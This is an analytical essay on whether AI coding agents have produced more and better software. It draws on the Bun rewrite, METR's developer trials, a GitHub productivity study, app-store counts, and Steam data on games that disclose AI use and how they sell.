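Bun's tests are written in a third language, so Sumner could run exactly the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. Where a test didn't settle a question, an agent could read the old code. The team later added a port of an existing tool that finds a certain kind of error in programs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the port passes all 51,210 of the original's checks. The team also ran both tools on 72 projects that it had deliberately misconfigured, and compared every error message by file, line and column.

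Karpathy expects AI to do best in this situation, and rebuilding old video games is another example. Hobbyists have long tried to recover games' source code from the finished product, a job that took volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the job suits AI agents because software can compare the rebuilt game with the original. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026), AI did the work so quickly that decomp.dev, a site for these hobbyists, announced in October that it was closing. AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs also appeared, and most of them largely worked. Errors matter more in a spreadsheet than in a game, because an accountant can't use a spreadsheet that is occasionally wrong.

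An answer key catches only the faults it covers, and more than a million checks missed the 19 faults in Bun. Matching the original also preserves any flaws in its design. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that his team had been "increasingly horrified" by Bun's code long before AI wrote any of it. Kelley has a grievance, since Bun had been one of Zig's best-known users and a donor of $60,000 a year. Still, Sumner deliberately asked for a faithful translation so that his team would recognise the code, and such a translation keeps the original's untidiness.

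A new program has no existing version to compare it with. When Shumer ordered an app in plain English, only he could judge whether it was the right one. Cognition finds that models have become very good at following long, exact specifications but still struggle to guess what a user wants and has not written down. The rewrites are therefore strong evidence that AI can reproduce existing software cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it can design good software from a short request.

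### A year later

The best evidence on long-term effects covers older tools. Hao He and colleagues (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from software that scans for likely mistakes. Both increases lasted, and He and colleagues found that they contributed to the slowdown. The projects that adopted Cursor may have already differed from the others in ways that explain some of these results, though comparing each project with its own past reduces that risk.

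Those projects used the tools of 2024 and 2025, roughly the generation whose changes METR's maintainers were rejecting. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so nobody can have a year's experience with its code. Bun's Rust code, the most closely watched example from 2026, was seven months old in December. The team has kept adding large features to it, so it is evidently possible to change.

But AI agents are making most of those changes. Piirainen counted 790 code submissions from Sumner in one month and 15,800 from Bun's automated account. That is over 500 a day, far more than a small team could read carefully. More than 5,000 proposed changes were also waiting for a decision. If agents can maintain what agents write, it matters less whether a person would find the code pleasant to work on. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift for this reason.

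The bakery could then ask an agent to change its tax rate and let it find all forty places. Cognition added similar tasks to FrontierCode 2.0, in which the request describes a bug in one place but the same bug also exists in another. A fix counts as incomplete if the agent repairs only the bug it was told about.

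## Has faster coding produced more software that people use?

If programmers in general have sped up anywhere near as much as the engineers who rewrote Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent, software stores and websites should be filling with new programs, and people should be using some of them. The programmer Mike Judge looked for these programs in September 2025 and could not find them.

### Where is the shovelware?

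Judge, an early and keen user of AI coding tools, had said they made him about 25% faster. After reading about METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers badly misjudged their own speed, he began to time his own work. The results were inconclusive, and he would have needed another four months of data to get a clear answer. So in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), he looked at the whole industry instead. He argued that if so many developers had become so productive, there should have been a flood of new apps, games and websites, including "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam". His counts of new releases showed no such increase.

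Whether an app has reached an app store can be checked, so this question does not depend on developers' impressions of their own speed. OSnews' *Vibecoding* went further and concluded that the tools were making nobody more productive.

Five days after Judge's essay appeared, the developer Justin Searls replied that much of its data stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools became useful. He added that few people had started using them properly even by the summer. *I've got your shovelware right here* (Searls, 2025) mentions a team that could spend as much as it liked on Anthropic's models, but none of its developers used the account in August. Searls had just made some shovelware himself, which took about three hours of his attention over two days. He wouldn't have bothered by hand, because it would have taken weeks.

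Searls also argued that a flood of new software isn't needed, because a single project finished faster proves that the tools can help. One such project supports the best-case claim, but not the economy claim that Judge was asking about.

By early 2026, posts had risen sharply in Show HN, a category on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News for things that users have made. In February, Walker (2026) called the rise "quite a hockey stick" in *The shovelware cometh* and wondered how many people were too embarrassed to show programs they didn't understand. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report an average of 3,846 posts a month over the latest year, up from 823 in early 2022.

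Gallagher and Dimmendaal, who work at Answer.AI, a company that builds AI tools, counted packages (code that programmers share for others to build on) in PyPI, the main library for the Python language. In *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), they found no lasting jump in new packages after ChatGPT's release, and the spikes they found came from spam and malware. Among the 1,500 most downloaded packages, the typical number of updates rose from five a year to six in 2022 and was back at five in 2025.

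The big exception was recent packages about AI, which typically had about 55 updates in 2023. Gallagher and Dimmendaal doubt that skill with AI explains most of the difference. Investors were putting a lot of money into AI software, and more money pays for more programmers working longer hours.

Later counts show faster growth, but the size of the change varies between package libraries. Malo and colleagues report that the number of new packages on PyPI, Python's library, grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year between ChatGPT and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025, and 23% a year since then. PyPI has only returned to about its old pace. Growth in Rust's equivalent library went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%, far above its earlier rate. Some of the new packages may be spam, and the date that best fits the change differs between libraries, so coding agents may not explain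 all of the increase.

### What METR found next

The trial that unsettled Judge was small but well designed. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

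Those results cover February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks now took 18% less time for the ten developers returning from the earlier trial, and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both margins of error include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

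METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI helps most, and this selection effect grew as the tools improved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

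AI modestly sped up the tasks that developers did submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained the most.

Estimated speedups are far larger for work that people chose to give to an agent. In a research note, METR (2026) estimated from records of Claude Code sessions that seven of its own staff did such tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster in January 2026. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on their real gain, because a person who does some tasks ten times faster probably doesn't produce ten times as much of value.

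Searls's project shows how the time AI saves can exceed the value it adds. If a program would have taken him three weeks by hand and took three hours with AI, he saved almost three weeks. But he would never have spent three weeks on it, so it can't have been worth that much of his time to him. Because of this difference, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in spring 2026 how much more value they thought they were creating with AI, instead of how much faster they were working.

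### From a line of code to a release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to find out whether faster coding leads to more finished software. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used its coding tools.

A programmer working on GitHub writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a "commit". In a "pull request", the programmer asks the project's other developers to review a set of commits and add them to the official version. From time to time, the developers package the code as a numbered release for users.

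The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work through a whole task on their own and then submit a pull request.

Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because programmers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, and many apparent non-users have AI on their own computers. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each user with a developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The matched developer had to have opened a pull request on the same date (or in the same week, for some tools) and made about as many commits over the previous 11 weeks. The researchers then compared how much the two developers' activity had changed 21 to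 30 weeks later, when the excitement of a new tool should have passed.

Two comparisons tested whether the method would find gains where there were none. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, had a burst of activity that soon disappeared. Those who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool that may well make people more productive, settled at 23% more commits, while those who adopted interactive agents settled at 109% more. Even if Docker has no effect and the whole 23% comes from busy people adopting new tools, subtracting it leaves a gain of 86 percentage points for the agents.

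The estimates are further supported by the parallel paths that users and their matches followed before the users adopted AI, and the estimate for autocomplete is in line with earlier field experiments. The effect of Claude Code rose sharply after a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, so the gains probably come largely from the models and not just from practice.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
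|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column is the sum of three separate estimates. The autocomplete users are from 2022 and the agent users are from 2025, so no single group of developers went from one commit to 2.8.

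Quartz (2026) compared the 741% increase in lines of code with the 20% increase in releases and wrote that the study suggests companies were wrong to expect more software from faster coding. But releases did increase, and lines of code exaggerate the gap because agents write wordier code than people do. Comparing the 20% with the doubling of commits is fairer, and that gap is still large.

The figure for releases is the least certain in the table and could be too high or too low. Releases also rose by 12% among developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool, so the agents' lead at this stage is only about eight points, which could be due to chance. The gain also varied widely between tools. Releases rose by 38% among developers who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, whom the researchers also count as users of interactive agents, and by 29% among users of Claude Code. The increase was close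 to zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent.

However, the calculation includes only developers who worked on a project with a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, which excludes most of the sample. It leaves out anyone who publishes a program for the first time because AI made it possible. The researchers also count only whether a project had a release in a given week, so a release as large as Bun 1.4 would count the same as an update that corrected a spelling mistake.

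### Why the gain shrinks on the way

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a bottleneck. Coding is faster, but somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the result and get it ready for users, and these steps limit how much more software a team can release. MIT Sloan's account of the study mentions developers who can now do a day's work in minutes. Even if that is true of their coding, their team may release new versions about as often as before.

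How tight the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At high values, plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other. The researchers estimate 0.25 for the output of one stage and the effort needed at the next, which is close to the shoes. With that value, the formula for output is:

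output = (aX⁻³ + (1 − a)E⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the AI-made input, E is human effort, and a, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight on X. The power is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Because the powers are negative, a very large X adds almost nothing to the sum inside the brackets, so the scarce input largely determines the result.

The following round numbers illustrate the effect and are not the paper's estimates. Let a = 0.5 and E = 1, so that output is 1 when X is 1. If X, the AI-made input, rises to 2.8, the X term shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.02 and output rises to about 1.24. Unlimited X would remove the term entirely but raise output only to 1.26. With X at 2.8, increasing human effort, E, by half raises output from 1.24 to 1.80. A tool that made people 50% more effective at reviewing would therefore raise output more than a tool that wrote unlimited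 code.

The paper's model links five steps of this kind, from lines of code to releases, and gives the earlier stage in each step a weight of about 0.75. With those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, yet the measured gain from autocomplete was 10%.

This suggests, but does not prove, that human effort is the limit. The researchers call their model highly stylised, and they chose its two numbers to fit the results for autocomplete, a tool from 2022. Other causes would produce a similar pattern. For example, a team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will not publish more versions by working faster.

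This limit can change as the tools improve. Agents raised commits and pull requests by far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, presumably because they also do some of the work at those later stages. If agents learn to review code reliably, or to write code that needs less review, more of the gain should reach users. Review was a bottleneck of this kind when maintainers rejected half of the AI changes that had passed their tests, but it was necessary while the code was that poor.

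### More apps, about the same use

To study the whole market, Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores up to May 2026. They left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled. Apple does not publish download counts, so they used the number of ratings as a proxy for use in its store.

| Store | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, spring 2026 | Use of new apps in their first three months |
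|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Flat |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before agents |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop programs) | No change in trend | No change in trend | Not reported |

The flood of new apps that Judge had looked for did arrive, at least at Apple, starting a few months after his data ended. The rise at Google Play is less impressive because it follows a decline from over 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020. The increase in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before coding agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete and chatbots to help a lot.

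More new apps appeared in Apple's and Google's stores in a given month of 2025 than a year earlier, but in total they attracted about as many ratings or downloads as those released a year earlier. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

There were probably somewhat more small successes in April 2026 than before coding agents, among a much larger number of apps that hardly anyone opened. If 21% of new Apple apps used to reach ten ratings and 14% do now, the number reaching ten stays level as long as the store receives one and a half times as many apps. By April 2026 it was receiving at least twice as many as before agents. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not even help people find something that suited them better. They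 reason that if the apps had helped, fewer would have failed to reach a small audience. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of successes can rise even when the share of failures does.

### Are the unused apps bad, or just hard to find?

The researchers say the apps may be unused because they are poor or because people haven't found them yet, and that their data can't separate the two explanations.

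There are good reasons to expect the new apps to be poor. When an app takes months to build, people build only those they believe in. When it takes an afternoon, they publish ideas they would once have dropped, and they may not spend the further weeks needed to polish the result. Malo and colleagues report that the makers of the Craft suite, one set of AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft programs, produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. They also report that users downloaded its files over four million times, though automatic updates inflate that number. Yet in their own plans, the makers typically rate the applications as only half ready for real work.

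There is also evidence for the other explanation. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, and each store has only so many places at the top of its search results. If the number of apps doubles and people's attention stays the same, the average new app will get half as many users even if it is just as good as before. Good software can also take years to catch on. Three months would have been far too short to judge Bruno, a free alternative to the popular programming tool Postman. Bruno dates from before ChatGPT, and it has reached 54% of Postman's yearly installations among the Mac users whom Malo and colleagues could count.

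Poor quality and limited attention are probably both at work. Because attention is limited, total use would stay flat however good the new apps were, so flat use isn't evidence that they are bad. It does count against the idea that AI has produced a wave of hits. Better evidence would be whether people who installed a new app kept it. If most of them deleted it within a week, the app was probably poor, and if they kept it, the problem was finding it. A store could learn more by promoting a random selection of new apps and seeing which ones people kept.

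Software with few users can still be worth making if it took little time to build. An app that took a team a year needs thousands of customers to justify the work, but one that took three hours, like Searls's, may be worthwhile if it helps ten people.

### Software that no store counts

Most programmers work for companies, on software that never appears in an app store or a public project, such as a bank's payment system. Demirer and colleagues' study does not capture improvements to this software. Their GitHub data cover only public work, and they could identify only about a quarter of the people who used autonomous agents there, because the rest did so entirely in private projects.

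Programs that people make for themselves are missing too. A baker who asks an agent for a small tool to plan the week's flour orders won't publish it. Some people no longer need a separate program because a chatbot does the job. Malo and colleagues looked for new open-source rivals to 12 commercial products and found none for QuillBot, which rewords sentences. Any chatbot will do the same.

Some evidence suggests that companies are building more of their own software. In a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The answers don't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. Most of this work may be small. In a 2026 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, more than 13,000 developers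 said they build software for in-house use. Of these, 77% make small scripts and 63% make tools for their team, while only 19% said they were replacing a paid supplier.

In U.S. national statistics, software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% of all software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while ready-made software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. This is good evidence that companies have not stopped buying software, but very weak evidence about how much they build, because the statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same ten programmers produced three times as much useful software for the same salaries, the official value of in-house software would not change.

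## Are games that use AI worse, and do they sell less?

Games allow a more direct comparison than phone apps because Steam, the biggest shop for PC games, requires developers to disclose AI-generated content and shows how many people reviewed each game and how many liked it. Judge looked on Steam in 2025 for a flood of AI-made clones and found none, but one has since arrived. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* reports 29,554 new games in 2026 by 1 December, against 21,170 in all of 2025. Of the 2026 games, 12,311 carry an AI disclosure.

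### What developers have to disclose

Valve, the company that runs Steam, introduced the rule in January 2024. Developers fill in a questionnaire before release, and Valve's guide to it, *Content Survey*, distinguishes two kinds of AI content. Pre-generated content is anything the developer made with AI tools beforehand, such as a painted background. Live-generated content is what AI makes while somebody is playing, such as a character's replies to whatever the player types. Valve's reviewers compare the developer's answers with the game, and the store page shows customers much of each answer.

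It has become less clear whether developers must disclose AI help with code. The guide's examples of pre-generated content were "art/code/sound/etc". Valve reworded the questionnaire in January 2026, and according to the games site GosuGamers, which quotes the new text, "efficiency gains" from AI tools are not its focus. It now asks about content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork, sound, story and translation. PC Gamer presumes that this exempts coding assistants, and McFerran (2026) states in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* that it does. A developer apparently has nothing to disclose if an AI agent writes the whole program and a person draws the pictures.

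Some developers mention code anyway. Of the 18,364 disclosures covered by We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, 13.9% mention code, 65.6% mention two-dimensional pictures, 28.9% mention store banners and other marketing art, 17.2% mention music, and only 2.2% mention content generated during play. An "AI game" in these statistics is therefore usually a game with some AI pictures. The label covers both a game with one AI painting on a wall and a game in which AI made nearly everything.

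Developers report their own AI use, and they have a motive to keep quiet if the label puts customers off. According to the games site Aftermath, Activision admitted to selling AI-made cosmetics (outfits and decorations for players) in Call of Duty only when the disclosure rule forced it to. Valve's reviewers check for AI use before release, but nobody can reliably tell whether a good picture was made with AI.

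Sulka Haro, who runs the games studio Mainframe Industries, examined all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026 for *Three years of AI on Steam*. Haro used archived store pages to find out when disclosures first appeared. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22% had added the disclosure after release, including one that added it 20 months later. Most of these late additions came around the January 2026 rewording. Before the disclosures were added, anyone counting them would have counted those games as human-made.

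### From 1.7% to 49.9%

A Reddit user counted disclosures of generative AI use on about 63,600 Steam games. According to the Japanese news report *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026), the share of games with a disclosure was 1.7% for those released in January 2024, 26.4% for October 2025 and 49.9% for October 2026. The January 2024 figure is a poor starting point, because most developers releasing a game that month had submitted it before Valve began asking about AI use. Haro's share jumps from about 1% to about 7% in February 2024, when the first games under the new rule came out, so 7% is a fairer baseline.

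Other counts give different figures for 2026. GamesRadar+ took its numbers from SteamDB, a database of Steam games, and GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* comes from a similar database. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* gives Haro's yearly shares.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% (to October) |
| SteamDB | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% (to 1 December) |
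| GaugeDB | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% (year to date) |
| Haro | 10.9% | 19.9% | 30.8% (to July) |

The figures in the last column differ mostly because they cover different periods. October's 49.9% is for a single month, GaugeDB's 41.0% is an average over a year in which the share kept climbing, and Haro stopped counting in July. The figures are consistent with each other. Subtracting GaugeDB's totals for earlier years from Haro's census leaves about 11,000 games for 2026. If 30.8% of those had a disclosure, and 41.0% of GaugeDB's 30,700 games for the year did, then about 47% of the games released after Haro's cut-off did. The same calculation implies that new games have been coming out since the cut-off at more than twice the rate of the first half of the year.

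The smaller gaps for 2024 and 2025 probably come from differences in what each count includes. For example, GaugeDB can't access the store pages of adult-only games, which would lower its share if makers of those games use AI images more than other developers do.

New games have also surged on itch.io, a site where independent developers publish small games. 松本 reports that people created about 3,000 game pages a day there in early August 2026 and about 6,000 by the end of October, but downloads and purchases did not double. When asked why, itch.io invited people to guess. This resembles the app stores, where new apps multiplied but their total use stayed flat.

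### Almost no games make money

Haro found that games with an AI disclosure accounted for 60% to 90% of the growth in monthly releases, depending on the period. Releases without a disclosure rose from about 1,030 a month to 1,320, while releases with one rose from about 13 to 530. When 2026 so far is compared with all of 2025, disclosed games account for about 77% of the growth in GaugeDB's count and 91% in SteamDB's.

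Almost none of these games make money, but Haro stresses that almost no other games do either. The top 1% of all the games took about 94% of estimated revenue, and ten games took about 62%. About 28% of games had no reviews. Alinea Analytics found that only 17% of one month's launches ever had more than ten people playing at once, and GamesRadar+ cites this as evidence of AI slop. But the figure covers all launches, including demos, add-ons and games made without AI, so it shows how crowded Steam is and is weak evidence about AI.

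Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so Haro estimated them from reviews with the Boxleiter method, which counts about 30 copies sold for each review and multiplies the copies by the price. A $10 game with 50 reviews would have sold about 1,500 copies for $15,000. The developer receives much less, because Steam keeps 30% and many customers buy at a discount. Haro considers the estimates accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they are very crude for small games. The median game with any reviews made an estimated $300, which is the estimate for a $10 game with a single review.

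Haro compared games released in the same month, so that they had had about the same time to collect reviews. Games that disclosed AI use reached 100 reviews (about 3,000 sales) at only 55% of the rate of the others, and this ratio had not improved in two years. These figures don't support GamesRadar+'s conclusion from the census that games using AI are just as likely to fail as games without it.

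If 20 of every 100 games without an AI disclosure get that far, then 11 of every 100 with one do. The games with a disclosure are only about half as likely to succeed, even though the failure rates, 80% and 89%, are close. AI's share of sales grew from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026 because there were more AI games, not because each one did better. The share also varies a lot, since two hits can bring in most of a quarter's AI revenue.

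The Reddit user's figures look worse for AI. Among 2026 releases, 47% of games with fewer than 10 reviews disclosed AI use, but only 14% of those with 1,000 or more did. About 40% of all the year's releases disclosed it, so a game that did was roughly a quarter as likely to reach 1,000 reviews as one that didn't. Part of that gap is due to age, because October's games were the most likely to use AI and have had little time to collect reviews. Haro's month-by-month comparison avoids this problem.

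### Four reviews against seven

In *AI in Games* (2025), Ross Burton, head of data at the games market analysis company Game Oracle, tried to estimate how many reviews a game would have received if its developer had not used AI. The study covers paid games released between January and October 2025 and counts the reviews each game got in its first month, when most sales happen. The sample was 9,879 games, 17.9% of them with an AI disclosure, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*.

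According to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*, games that disclosed AI use averaged four reviews in their first month, and other games averaged seven. These averages are almost certainly medians, because a single hit with 50,000 reviews would raise the mean of the roughly 8,100 other games by about six. Nearly 20% of the games that disclosed AI use got no reviews, compared with about 15% of the rest.

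Burton then used a statistical model to compare games with similar types, publisher backing, release timing and developer experience. Games with an AI disclosure still got about 53% fewer reviews, so a game that would otherwise have had 100 could expect about 47. The gap had been 43% before these adjustments (four reviews against seven), so it didn't shrink. If the AI games had done badly only because beginners without publishers made them, allowing for experience and publishers should have closed much of the gap.

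Burton's and Haro's results therefore agree more than the headlines about them do. Both found that games that disclosed AI use did about half as well as other games, though the studies covered different periods and used different measures. Haro measured the chance of ever passing 100 reviews and controlled only for launch month, while Burton measured the number of reviews in the first month and controlled for several other factors as well. The disagreement is over the reason for the gap, which has at least three possible explanations.

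### Weaker developers, weaker games or a disliked label

The gap may be a selection effect, since a developer who can't afford an artist probably can't afford to advertise either. Burton controlled for experience and publishers but not, as far as the published accounts show, for budgets. According to the study's estimate, quoted in PC Gamer, a hidden factor would have to nearly triple the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22% to explain the gap away. The lack of an artist could plausibly do both, so this requirement isn't very demanding.

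Haro's reading of the disclosures also suggests that the more successful AI games had more resources. Haro compared the 138 AI games with at least 1,000 reviews to a random 400 with fewer than 50. The successful games were three times as likely to mention AI voices (24% against 8%) and translation (18% against 6%), while the failures were more likely to mention pictures (72% against 57%). Developers who translate a game expect to sell it abroad. The failures' disclosures were also shorter, typically 13 words against 22, and 35% were a single line of ten words or fewer, which may mean that their developers put less work into the games too.

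The AI content may also make the games worse. A game's Steam rating is the share of reviewers who give it a thumbs up. Among games with at least 100 reviews, Burton found a typical rating of 84.6% for games that disclosed AI use and 88.3% for those that didn't. The Reddit user found averages of 77% and 83%, respectively, among 2026 releases with at least 50 reviews. These gaps of about four to six points are modest, and much smaller than the gap in sales. The ratings also leave out everyone who looked at the pictures and didn't buy the game.

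*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports a bigger gap, 11.9 points, but explains why it can't be read as an effect of AI. The comparison group had a median rating of 97.8% and no game below 80%, so the AI games were compared only with highly rated ones.

Players may also avoid or punish games simply for carrying an AI label. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that Sweeney, who runs Epic Games and its rival store, calls Steam's disclosure rule irresponsible and says it makes success much harder for developers. But in a GamesIndustry.biz survey of people who work in games, reported by PC Gamer, 88.4% said Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI.

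There is some evidence that the label affects reviews. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) analysed the words in Steam reviews and found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclose AI use. Resentment of AI could explain this, but so could visibly bad AI pictures. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) adds that developers get no credit for disclosing only some of their AI use, such as AI sound when players can see faults in the artwork. However, Digital Citizen points out that many customers probably never read the disclosure, which is only one section of a long store page.

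Burton found that AI made no difference to low-quality games, while studios with experience and an audience could lose 40% to 60% of their sales. Burton calls this a stigma that punishes developers who would otherwise have succeeded. The pattern fits the idea that players expect a studio with money to pay artists. It could also arise because a bad game by an unknown developer gets two or three reviews with or without AI, so it has almost no sales to lose.

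Undisclosed AI use makes this evidence harder to interpret. Developers can hide AI art that passes for human work more easily than art with obvious flaws, such as six-fingered characters. Games that disclose AI may therefore include a disproportionate share with obvious AI, which would make AI look worse for sales than it is. Late disclosures have the opposite effect, because successful studios have more reason to correct their store pages than developers who have abandoned a failed game. Some of the AI games missing from the count are therefore failures.

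Haro's dates can help separate the effect of the label from the effect of the game's quality. When a developer adds the disclosure months after release, the game usually stays much the same and only the label changes. If reviews and sales then fall faster than those of similar games of the same age, the label is probably responsible. The main problem is that some developers may disclose only after players catch them using AI, and the scandal could then also contribute to the fall.

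### Hits, a withdrawn prize and refusals

Players don't reject every game that contains AI material. GamesRadar+ lists Arc Raiders, Crimson Desert and NBA 2K27 among the games with an AI disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) calls Arc Raiders a "surprise smash hit" and reports that its developer found the backlash against AI "sensational". PC Gamer reports that Crimson Desert sold millions of copies in 2026, though its makers had used AI-generated placeholders, temporary pictures that artists are supposed to replace before release.

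Such hits show that some AI content need not ruin a game made by a large team, but they are weak evidence that AI makes games good. *AI as a Democratizing Force* gives an estimate of $660 million in combined sales for games that disclosed using AI, and GamesRadar+ names Call of Duty: Black Ops 6 and Stellaris among them. The Call of Duty series and Stellaris, which came out in 2016, both had large followings before ChatGPT appeared.

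Clair Obscur: Expedition 33, a role-playing game, won many awards in 2025. The Indie Game Awards withdrew its prizes when it came out that the developers had used AI placeholders, according to a GamesRadar+ headline. The judges had admired the same game, so the withdrawal was about the awards' principles, although critics of AI sometimes cite it as a judgement on quality. If anything, the case shows that experts playing a game may not notice a small amount of AI in its production.

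GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reports refunds and negative reviews for Big Walk, a cooperative game, after its developers admitted using AI. This comes closer than the sales statistics to testing the effect of the AI label, because the players were reacting to news about a game they already had. But it is only one game, and the angriest customers are the most likely to write reviews.

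Some companies refuse to use AI, at least in public. Hooded Horse, a publisher of strategy games, bans AI art from everything it publishes, and a lead developer at Pocketpair, which makes Palworld, says the company stays away from AI because players hate it. Jagex, the maker of RuneScape, had also said it did not use generative AI for its games or artwork. But according to a headline on Steam Hype, the site McFerran writes for, Jagex had to admit in October 2026 that a RuneScape trailer contained generative AI.

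### Has AI made a good game by itself?

Some games are made almost entirely with AI, and most of them are cheap. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* describes Android Who Dreams of Stars, a story told in still pictures, whose developer used AI for the artwork, sound, story, translation and store page. PC Gamer's writer asked whether AI had written the plot. Another developer released a difficult action game in the style of Dark Souls, and only 25% of its reviews were positive. That developer concedes in GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop* that the apparent lack of effort was "a fair reading of what is on screen".

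By December 2026 there was no clear example of a well-reviewed game that AI had made almost entirely. The closest is Slotbound, in which players pull a slot machine's lever to summon an army. Its solo developer, Optima Arch, used generative AI throughout and had said so months before release. GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* reports that the game came out on 13 November, sold over 200,000 copies in six days, and has 91% positive reviews. The developer's own figure for first-week sales is $1.33 million.

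Slotbound is good evidence for the best-case claim and against the idea that players will always punish a game for disclosing AI use. It doesn't show that AI can make a good game without much human help. Optima Arch calls it an "AI-assisted game" and worked on it for over a year, and the public accounts don't say how much of the design, code or art came from AI. One hit among more than 12,000 disclosed games is also unsurprising. In Haro's census, 138 of roughly 9,400 AI games, or about 1.5%, reached 1,000 reviews. At that rate, around 180 of the disclosed 2026 releases would eventually do the same.

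The case also shows a limit of Burton's question of how a game would have done without AI. Optima Arch turned to AI for lack of a traditional background in making games, so without AI there might have been no Slotbound to compare. A developer in that position can lose half the audience to the label and still be far better off than with no game. An established studio that could have hired an artist has much more to lose from the label.

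## Are AI-written books and AI-made images any good?

The Steam statistics depend on developers disclosing that they used AI. Researchers who study books can instead use software that estimates from the text whether AI wrote it. Amazon, which has over two thirds of the world's ebook market, asks authors whether a book contains AI-generated content but doesn't show customers the answer.

### Three times as many new books

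Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted the English-language ebooks that appeared on Amazon each month. Releases rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. The travel category grew fastest, with nine times as many new books in its peak month of 2025 as in its peak month of 2022.

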